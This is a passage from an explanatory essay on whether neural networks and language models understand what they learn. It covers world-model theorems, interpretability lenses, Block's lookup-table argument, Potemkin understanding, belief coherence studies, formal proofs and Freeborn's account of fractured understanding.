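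A negative result like this shows that the network hadn't organised what it learned around force and mass. It doesn't prove that the network contains no trace of the law, because further training might fail to use information that is there. Networks seem to build as much of a model as their predictions require, which is sometimes very little. The Othello networks in the same study fit this pattern, since they often confused boards that allowed the same moves.

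### What a capable agent must contain

Some tasks do require a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain one. By a world model they mean the probability of each possible result of each action in each state of the environment. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and its rules never change. From any state, some series of actions leads to any other.
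- The agent has at least two actions to choose from and can observe the whole state.
- For every goal made of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For example, δ = 0.5 means that it does at least half as well as the best agent could.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot can push a door that opens with a probability of 0.3, which we don't know. We give it this goal: either press the left button and then have the door open at most r times in 200 pushes, or press the right button and have it open more than r times. If r is 20, a competent agent presses the right button, and if r is 100, it presses the left. By trying different values of r, we find that it switches at around 60, and 60/200 = 0.3. We have learned how the door behaves just from the agent's choices. For a true probability P, the error of such an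 estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the door, with n = 201, this is about 0.05 for a perfect agent and about 0.06 for one that does half as well as possible. Longer goals therefore require a more accurate model, even in an agent that often fails. Very rare events are an exception, because an agent can do well overall without learning their probabilities precisely.

Richens and colleagues prove that we may learn nothing about the probabilities from an agent that pursues only immediate results, even a perfect one. This result fits the behavior of the Manhattan models, which did well one turn at a time but failed when a detour changed the task.

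The method's assumptions are strict, but it still worked when some were violated. In a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers trained agents that failed completely at some goals and still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues for a similar result when the agent can't observe everything.

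The word "contain" can mislead, because the theorem concerns only an agent's policy, which is the rule linking its situation and goal to its next action. The theorem holds however the agent works inside, so it applies equally to a planner and to a table listing the best action for every goal and every history. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses the model, or established what the agent knows. The theorem guarantees that the information is in the policy, but researchers would still have to look inside the agent to find out whether anything there represents the door.

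### States on the verge of becoming words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which here measure how much a slight increase in an activation would change the likelihood of each possible output word. The lens averages these effects over many contexts to find the words that an internal state tends to make more likely.

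Suppose someone asks a model how many legs a web-spinning animal has. When the model is about to write "eight", it might have an internal state that usually makes "spider" more likely. The lens would label that state "spider", even though the word never appears in the answer.

The states that the lens finds lie in a band of intermediate layers. Gurnee and colleagues argue that these states work like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think underlies conscious access in people. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares them to a deliberate plan about where to shop, which a person can describe and control, unlike the circuits that adjust posture. A summary, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), reports that the states had all five properties on which the argument relies.

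The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache wrote the commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) after several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers. The Anthropic report changed during those discussions, partly in response to their questions, so the commentary is expert scrutiny but not an independent replication. *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, points out that the finding doesn't show whether Claude has experiences.

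The lens carries less risk than a trained probe of having learned the task by itself, because it relies on how the model's internal states affect its output instead of on examples that a researcher has labelled. But its labels are words, and a state labelled "spider" is one that tends to make the model write "spider". That would be true whether the state is about spiders or about the kinds of text in which people mention them.

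### What is the structure about?

These findings count against the view that training can only store examples or record which words go together. If we know which disc researchers flipped inside the Othello network, we can predict its new moves, even on boards that no game could produce. Statistics about which moves usually follow which wouldn't let us do that. This is the kind of evidence that Titus asked for, at least for a simple game. Internal evidence can also rule out candidates for what a state represents, since a state that doesn't change with a disc's colour can't represent that colour.

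But the structure alone doesn't determine what the numbers stand for, just as it didn't for the squaring network. With 7 hours instead of 113, the rotation method can count days of the week, since four days after day 5 is day 2. With 12, it can count the months of the year or the notes of the chromatic scale.

The Othello network raises the same problem more sharply. A program generated its 20 million training games by choosing legal moves at random, so there was never a board with discs on it. Li and colleagues also trained a network on championship games played between people, and their probes could read the board from that network too, though with more errors. If a network trained on games like the championship ones and another trained on lists of moves from a program ended up with identical parameters, examining them would reveal no difference. Yet on theories that make content depend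 on history, the state for a certain square might be about a disc in the first network and only about a step in a program's calculation in the second.

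## What can performance tests show about understanding?

Examining a network's internal states is slow, so most people who want to know whether a system understands something ask it questions. Alan Turing proposed such a test in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that passing such a test can't be what makes a system intelligent, because a machine could pass it by looking up stored replies.

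### A table of every conversation

Block's test lasts a fixed time, such as an hour. Only so many keystrokes fit into an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Suppose that an enormous team of programmers writes out every one in which the machine's side makes sense. The machine then works like this:

1. The judge types a message, A.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types the reply it contains, B.
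3. The judge types another message, C. The machine picks a stored conversation that begins with A, B and C, types the next reply, and carries on in this way until the hour is over.

Block imagined a machine whose replies all make sense because its programmers checked them in advance. He thought the machine would still have no more intelligence than a toaster, and concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it.

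Nobody could build this table. If the judge could choose among 1,000 messages at each turn, a conversation of 20 turns could go 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ ways, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Block anticipated the objection and replied that he needs only a machine that is possible in principle, since his conclusion is about what intelligence is. That is a fair defence of the conclusion, but people who test systems want to know about the ones that exist. If a model with a trillion parameters gives sensible answers to questions that nobody prepared for it, it must be using something far more compact than Block's table.

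Freeborn makes this precise with the principle of minimum description length. Let L(D) be the length of the shortest plain listing of some data, L(H) the length of a rule, and L(D | H) the length of whatever one must add to the rule to recover the data exactly. The rule captures a pattern only if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

A list of the squares of the whole numbers from 0 to 999 takes about 20,000 binary digits, at 20 digits per square. Suppose a program for multiplying takes 500 digits and gets ten of the squares wrong. Each correction takes 10 digits to identify the number and 20 to give its square, so the ten corrections take 300. The program and its corrections take 800 digits in total, far fewer than the list's 20,000, so the program has captured a pattern despite its mistakes. A table of stored answers saves no digits over the list, and it grows with every new example.

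Language models mostly rely on compact patterns rather than memorized text. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, accepts that they sometimes reproduce passages from their training text, but says most of their output recombines patterns from many sources. Success on new questions is good evidence that a model has learned such patterns, but not that it has learned the right ones. For example, the rule "pictures taken indoors show cats" is very short and would compress a badly chosen photo collection very well. Freeborn therefore treats compression as necessary for understanding but not sufficient.

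### Why exams work for people

If a student correctly answers five questions about haikus, a teacher can reasonably conclude that the student could recognise thousands of haikus. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why this inference works. People misunderstand a concept in only a few of the many possible ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake every time, so a well-chosen question exposes it.

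Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that returns 1 for texts that fit the concept and 0 for texts that don't. Let f* be the correct interpretation and F the set of interpretations that people have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that only people with the correct interpretation answer correctly. In symbols, if f belongs to F and agrees with f* on the keystone, then f = f*.

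Suppose every person interprets "haiku" in one of three ways: correctly, as a poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, or as any poem with three lines. A teacher can then use a single question as a keystone by showing a poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables and asking whether it is a haiku. Only people with the correct interpretation will say no. But a network might have learned to accept any three-line poem with fewer than 60 letters. If the teacher's poem has 62 letters, the network also says no and passes, although it will misclassify many other poems.

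The exam distinguishes between the functions that people tend to learn, but a network may have learned one that no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues show that a keystone designed for people is a valid test of a model if models and people have the same possible interpretations. It would be enough for models to have no misunderstandings that people lack. Without such an assumption, a score of 95% still supports the prediction that the model will score about 95% on more questions from the same source. Mancoridis and colleagues point out that researchers used to draw only this narrower conclusion, and did not credit a network that classified X-rays well with understanding vision.

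A result can also depend on what surrounds the network, as with the two ARC-AGI-3 scores for one model. Lin cites a genomics test on which a system that gave a language model access to gene databases scored 0.83, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. In another study Lin describes, GPT-4 alone outscored doctors using conventional resources by 16 percentage points in diagnosing written cases, but doctors with access to GPT-4 outscored those using conventional resources by only 2 points. When researchers later had each doctor and the model assess a case separately and then combined the assessments, the doctors' accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% for doctors with conventional resources.

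### Defining a concept and then misusing it

Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "Potemkin understanding" for cases where a model passes a keystone but has the wrong interpretation. The name comes from the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. It then supplied a word that didn't rhyme when they asked it to complete a poem in that scheme. When they asked about the result, it correctly answered that the words didn't rhyme.

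To find out how common this is, they tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The keystone was a definition, since we normally assume that someone who can define a haiku clearly knows what one is. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. For each concept that a model had defined correctly, the researchers then gave it three kinds of task:

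- Classification: decide whether an example fits the concept. The examples included poems from competitions held after the models' training data ended, cases written by economics students and posts from an online forum.
- Generation: produce an example that meets certain conditions, such as a game in which only one player has a dominant strategy.
- Editing: change an example so that it fits the concept or stops fitting it.

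The published classification rates are twice the share of wrong answers, so that guessing gives a rate of 1. The table shows half of each published rate to make the columns comparable.

| Wrong answers after a correct definition | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
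| All seven models | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

The researchers acknowledge that a definition alone may be too easy a keystone. They therefore simulated a stricter keystone that also required several correct classifications, but models that passed it did only modestly better on further questions.

In a separate check, the researchers asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a new conversation whether that text fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and o3-mini in under 2%. These contradictions are evidence that the model has no single interpretation of the concept that it applies every time. A model with a consistent but mistaken idea of a slant rhyme, for instance, would agree with its own examples.

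The results are strong evidence that a correct definition is a less reliable sign of understanding in these models than in a person. They are weaker evidence that the models make a pattern of errors no human would. The researchers didn't give the same tasks to people, but relied on their own judgement that someone who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. That judgement is convincing for the rhymes but less so for generation, because plenty of people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet would struggle to write one. The formal definition also treats any wrong answer as a misunderstanding, so a person who knew the rule but miscounted one line would have Potemkin understanding too.

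All the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages don't apply to the models of late 2026. The argument about keystones doesn't depend on those percentages. However well a new model does on an exam written for people, its score can't support the usual conclusion that it understands the material until someone shows that its remaining mistakes resemble human ones.

### One number behind sixteen answers

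The more recent *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) looks for coherence instead of contradictions. It starts from interpretationism, a philosophical view of belief. In the version it reports from Goldstein and Lederman, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. On this view, having a belief consists in being predictable in this way, so prediction is more than a sign of belief.

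Smolin and Wilder gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three domains. The cases concerned whether a patient with a given health profile has chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player in a transcript of the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two versions of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. They asked about each case in 16 ways, using three questions about how likely something was and 13 that called for a yes-or-no decision.

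Twelve of the decisions came in four sets of three, with probability thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%. In one version of the 20% decision, the model had to recommend screening a patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. In another, it could accept a bet that gained 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. If p is the probability of disease, the bet gains 4p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.2. The third version penalized a missed case four times as heavily as an unnecessary screening, which also gives a threshold of 20%. A model with a single degree of belief about the patient should therefore give the same answer to all three versions.

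The researchers assumed that one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For each decision, they fitted the formula

logit(chance of "yes") = α + β · logit(z)

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The parameter β must be positive, so a "yes" becomes more likely as z rises. With α = 2.77 and β = 2, for example, the model says yes 16% of the time when z is 0.1, half the time when z is 0.2, and 88% of the time when z is 0.4. A larger β makes the switch sharper.

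They fitted these parameters on some of the cases. For new cases, they worked out z from the three judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then worked out z from the decisions and used it to predict the judgements. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing gives 50%, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, the probability the model stated when asked recovered over 90% of the predictive power above chance.

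A good fit would mean less if it needed new parameters for every kind of question, so Smolin and Wilder also fitted a shared formula to two domains and two versions of the decision, then applied it to the remaining version in the remaining domain. The predictions for the best models remained highly accurate. Weaker models tended to require a higher probability when the same decision was framed as a bet, but this inconsistency had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

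Mancoridis and colleagues tested different models on different abilities, so these results don't necessarily contradict theirs. A model that acts consistently on the probabilities it states might still define a sonnet and fail to write one. Both studies found large differences in consistency between models, and in Smolin and Wilder's study coherence rose with general capability. That gives some reason to expect lower Potemkin rates in newer models, but it isn't a measurement of them.

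How much belief the results establish depends on what one requires of a belief. A short program that calculates a patient's risk from age and blood pressure, then compares it with the threshold in the question, would score perfectly in the kidney domain. Some interpretationists would accept that such a program has a very limited belief, as Dennett accepted for thermostats. Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

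As with networks trained on human labels, the results also don't show whether z is the model's estimate of how likely the patient is to have kidney disease or of how likely a doctor is to say so. Coherent beliefs can also be false, since a model could greatly overestimate every patient's risk and still be consistent.

It is also not obvious whose belief z would be. In another experiment, the researchers had two of the models write out their reasoning about a case five times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case came from differences in the written reasoning. The same parameters can therefore give different degrees of belief about the same patient, depending on the text the model has just written.

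### When a computer can check the proof

Mathematics is a special case because people can verify a proof without trusting its author. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a proof is a file in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the check succeeds, the theorem follows from its assumptions, whether a person, a neural network or a random process wrote the file.

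Lean checks that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. If someone formalising a claim about whole numbers accidentally assumes that n is both greater than 3 and less than 3, Lean will accept a very short proof of any conclusion, because no number meets both conditions.

FrontierMath, the best-known test of hard mathematics, uses a program to compare each answer with the known solution, so an AI can get a problem right without giving a correct proof. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score on Tier 4, the hardest set, was about 5% when it appeared in July 2025 with 50 problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI, which runs the test, published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected set of 43. The update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath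 problems, which shows that even answer keys written by experts need checking. QbitAI reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set and later solved the one problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many, but not all, include Lean proofs, so the figure of 722 is not a count of verified theorems. The Next Web (October 2026), in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, reports OpenAI's warning that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

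A verified proof of a new theorem can't have come from a table of stored proofs, because nobody had written it. It could in principle have come from blind search. A program that generates every possible file in order of length and runs the checker on each would eventually find a proof of every provable theorem without understanding any of them. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ files of 100 symbols, far too many to check. Any system that finds long proofs in practice must have a good way of telling which steps are promising.

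The skill a test measures may be spread over several parts of a system. Lin describes AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes solutions, a separate program scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for more proposals. On 67 mathematical problems, it rediscovered the best known solutions to most and found better solutions to several. Lin attributes such discoveries to search guided by an evaluator, not to the model alone.

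Mathematicians also want more from a proof than certainty. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem in 1976, a computer checked nearly 2,000 cases, and some mathematicians complained that the proof showed that the theorem was true but not why. We expect someone who understands a proof to know which assumptions it depends on and to be able to adapt its main idea to a related problem. People who can find a proof can usually do both, but inferring these abilities from a proof again relies on how people learn.

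To test whether a model understands a proof it has produced, researchers could remove an assumption from the theorem so that it becomes false, then ask the model whether the same argument still works. Pointing to the step that now fails would be better evidence of comprehension than producing another correct proof.

### Real but fractured understanding

Such tests need a definition of understanding that says what would count as passing. Freeborn proposes a deliberately undemanding one, which he calls systematic understanding. A system understands a property of its target to the extent that it meets four conditions:

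- It contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
- That model tracks the property without simply memorising it.
- Bridge principles connect parts of the model to parts of the target.
- The system can use the model to derive predictions about the property, at least approximately.

"Adequate" means good enough for the purpose, so the model may simplify or distort. Bridge principles include the encoding of inputs and the decoding rule for outputs. Freeborn therefore holds that understanding often belongs to the whole working system, not the network alone. To stop people from supplying whatever the system lacks, he counts an encoding or decoding step only if it is fixed in advance and runs automatically in normal use. A probe that researchers train afterwards may provide evidence about the model, but it doesn't count towards what the system can do.

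One of his examples is a network with 4,481 parameters that learned the shape of a ring doughnut. Its training data were points in space, each paired with a number that was zero on the doughnut's surface and nonzero elsewhere. No single point shows that the doughnut has a hole, but the surface the network learned had exactly one. Freeborn credits the system with understanding this property. A separate program reconstructed the surface and counted the hole, so his conclusion depends on whether that program counts as part of the system.

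Freeborn suggests detecting memorisation by changing features of the target that shouldn't affect the property and checking whether the predictions stay roughly the same. A system that recognises a cat indoors should also recognise it outdoors. Understanding is then a matter of degree, and a system understands more if its predictions stay stable under more kinds of irrelevant change. Block's table is at the bottom of this scale.

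Freeborn thinks that networks often meet these conditions, but rarely in the way that scientists hope for. Under what he calls the ideal of scientific understanding, a few explicit principles explain many different phenomena, as Newton's laws explain both cannonballs and planets. According to his fractured understanding hypothesis, what networks typically learn is a patchwork:

- The network's internal variables often don't match the natural ones, as when it records Othello discs as "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white.
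- It often relies on many local rules where one general rule would do. Freeborn cites a study by Nikankin and colleagues, in which language models did arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb.
- A small change in the input can bring a different local rule into play, so the output may change abruptly even though nothing important has changed.
- Some of the rules hold only in the training data.
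- Different factors may be mixed together across many units, which makes it hard to reuse one without the others.

Freeborn gives three reasons why patchworks are common. A flexible network can form many of them, gradient descent often reaches one before anything more general, and once the loss is low, training exerts little pressure to replace it.

The hypothesis affects what a test score can show. Freeborn borrows a distinction from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who calls a theory unified if evidence for one part supports the others, and "monstrous" if it merely joins separate claims. Newton's theory is unified, so an accurate prediction about the Moon gives us more confidence in its predictions about tides. In a patchwork, a correct answer is evidence only about questions that the same patch handles. While the network that learned clock addition was still memorising, a correct answer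 to one sum gave no reason to trust it on another. Once it had learned rotation, the same mechanism produced every answer. A high score is therefore better evidence about untested questions if we already know that one mechanism produced the answers.

The hypothesis is hard to refute as a description, because almost every system succeeds at some things and fails at others, and Freeborn says that networks may also have understanding that isn't fractured. His account of when patchworks disappear is easier to test. He expects more unified understanding if training keeps pushing the network towards simplicity and the subject has a simple rule that the network can represent. Researchers could vary these conditions separately and see whether success on some questions better predicts success on others.

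Freeborn thinks that much human understanding is also a patchwork. A physicist who catches a ball doesn't calculate its path from Newton's equations, and the skill that works on Earth would probably fail on the Moon. Freeborn still counts this skill as understanding. He limits his claims mainly to systems with a clear target, such as a board game. For language models, he says, researchers would first have to establish whether the model understands language, and then whether this gives it an understanding of the world.

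### One set of results, several verdicts

Some accounts of understanding require more than Freeborn's. One requires causal knowledge, which Freeborn mentions as a possible extension. This includes the difference between P(p | X = x), the probability of p when we observe X = x, and P(p | do(X = x)), its probability when we set X to x ourselves. Suppose that storms follow 80% of low barometer readings but occur on only 10% of days overall. Someone who sees a low reading should put the probability of a storm at 80%, but someone who pushes the needle down by hand should leave it at 10%. A network trained only on weather records could predict storms well from the barometer without representing this difference.

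Other accounts require a body or experience for understanding. Lin separates functional understanding, the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential understanding that people have. He thinks current models have a good deal of functional understanding in limited domains but not the human kind, because they have no bodies, don't keep learning while in use and lack stable internal states of the right sort.

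Some of these requirements are too strict as conditions for understanding itself. People with severe amnesia may be unable to form lasting new memories, but they can still understand what someone says to them. The requirement of experience is harder to assess because no score on a physics or poetry test shows whether a system experiences anything.

The same results can satisfy one of these definitions but not another. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) reports an unfinished experiment in which AI systems acting as scientists study simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws. In the 20 completed trials of this kind, the systems' laws passed a prediction test 8 times, and the systems recovered the true mechanism 5 times. Systems often succeeded at one without the other. In five trials about drag, the force that slows a moving object, all five laws predicted well enough to pass, but only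 one had the right exponent. In five trials with an altered law of gravity, four systems found an exponent close to the true value of about 2.3, but only one passed the long-range prediction test. Only 23 of the 60 planned trials had been attempted, too few to give reliable success rates.

A wrong law can predict well over a limited range. Suppose that the true drag is v^1.7, where v is the speed, and a system proposes 0.94v². For speeds between 1 and 1.5, the proposed law is within about 6% of the true value. At a speed of 10, it gives 94 where the true value is about 50. A law with the right exponent can also predict badly, because a small error in the strength of a force can add up over a long orbit.

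The table applies the accounts to the two kinds of mismatch, though none of the philosophers discussed these trials. Interpretationism is a theory of belief, which is only part of what most people mean by understanding.

| Account | Good predictions, wrong exponent | Right exponent, poor long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Block on intelligence | Depends on how the system found the law | Depends on how the system found the law |
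| Interpretationism | Believes a false law, if its other answers fit that law | Believes the right law, if its other answers fit it |
| Freeborn's systematic understanding | Some, if the predictions survive irrelevant changes | Little of the long-range motion, though perhaps some of the force |
| Causal understanding | Partial at best, since a large enough change of speed would expose the error | Some, if the law gives the right effect of changing the distance |
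| Ideal of scientific understanding | Falls short, because the principle is wrong | Comes closer, because the principle is explicit and nearly right |
| Embodied or experiential understanding | The result is no evidence either way | The result is no evidence either way |

More trials could change several of these verdicts. Testing the drag laws at ten times the original speed would show which ones hold only near that speed. Asking the systems for forecasts, explanations and bets about the same object would show whether their answers are consistent with a single law. Someone who thinks understanding requires experience could accept all of those results and still say the systems understand nothing about drag.
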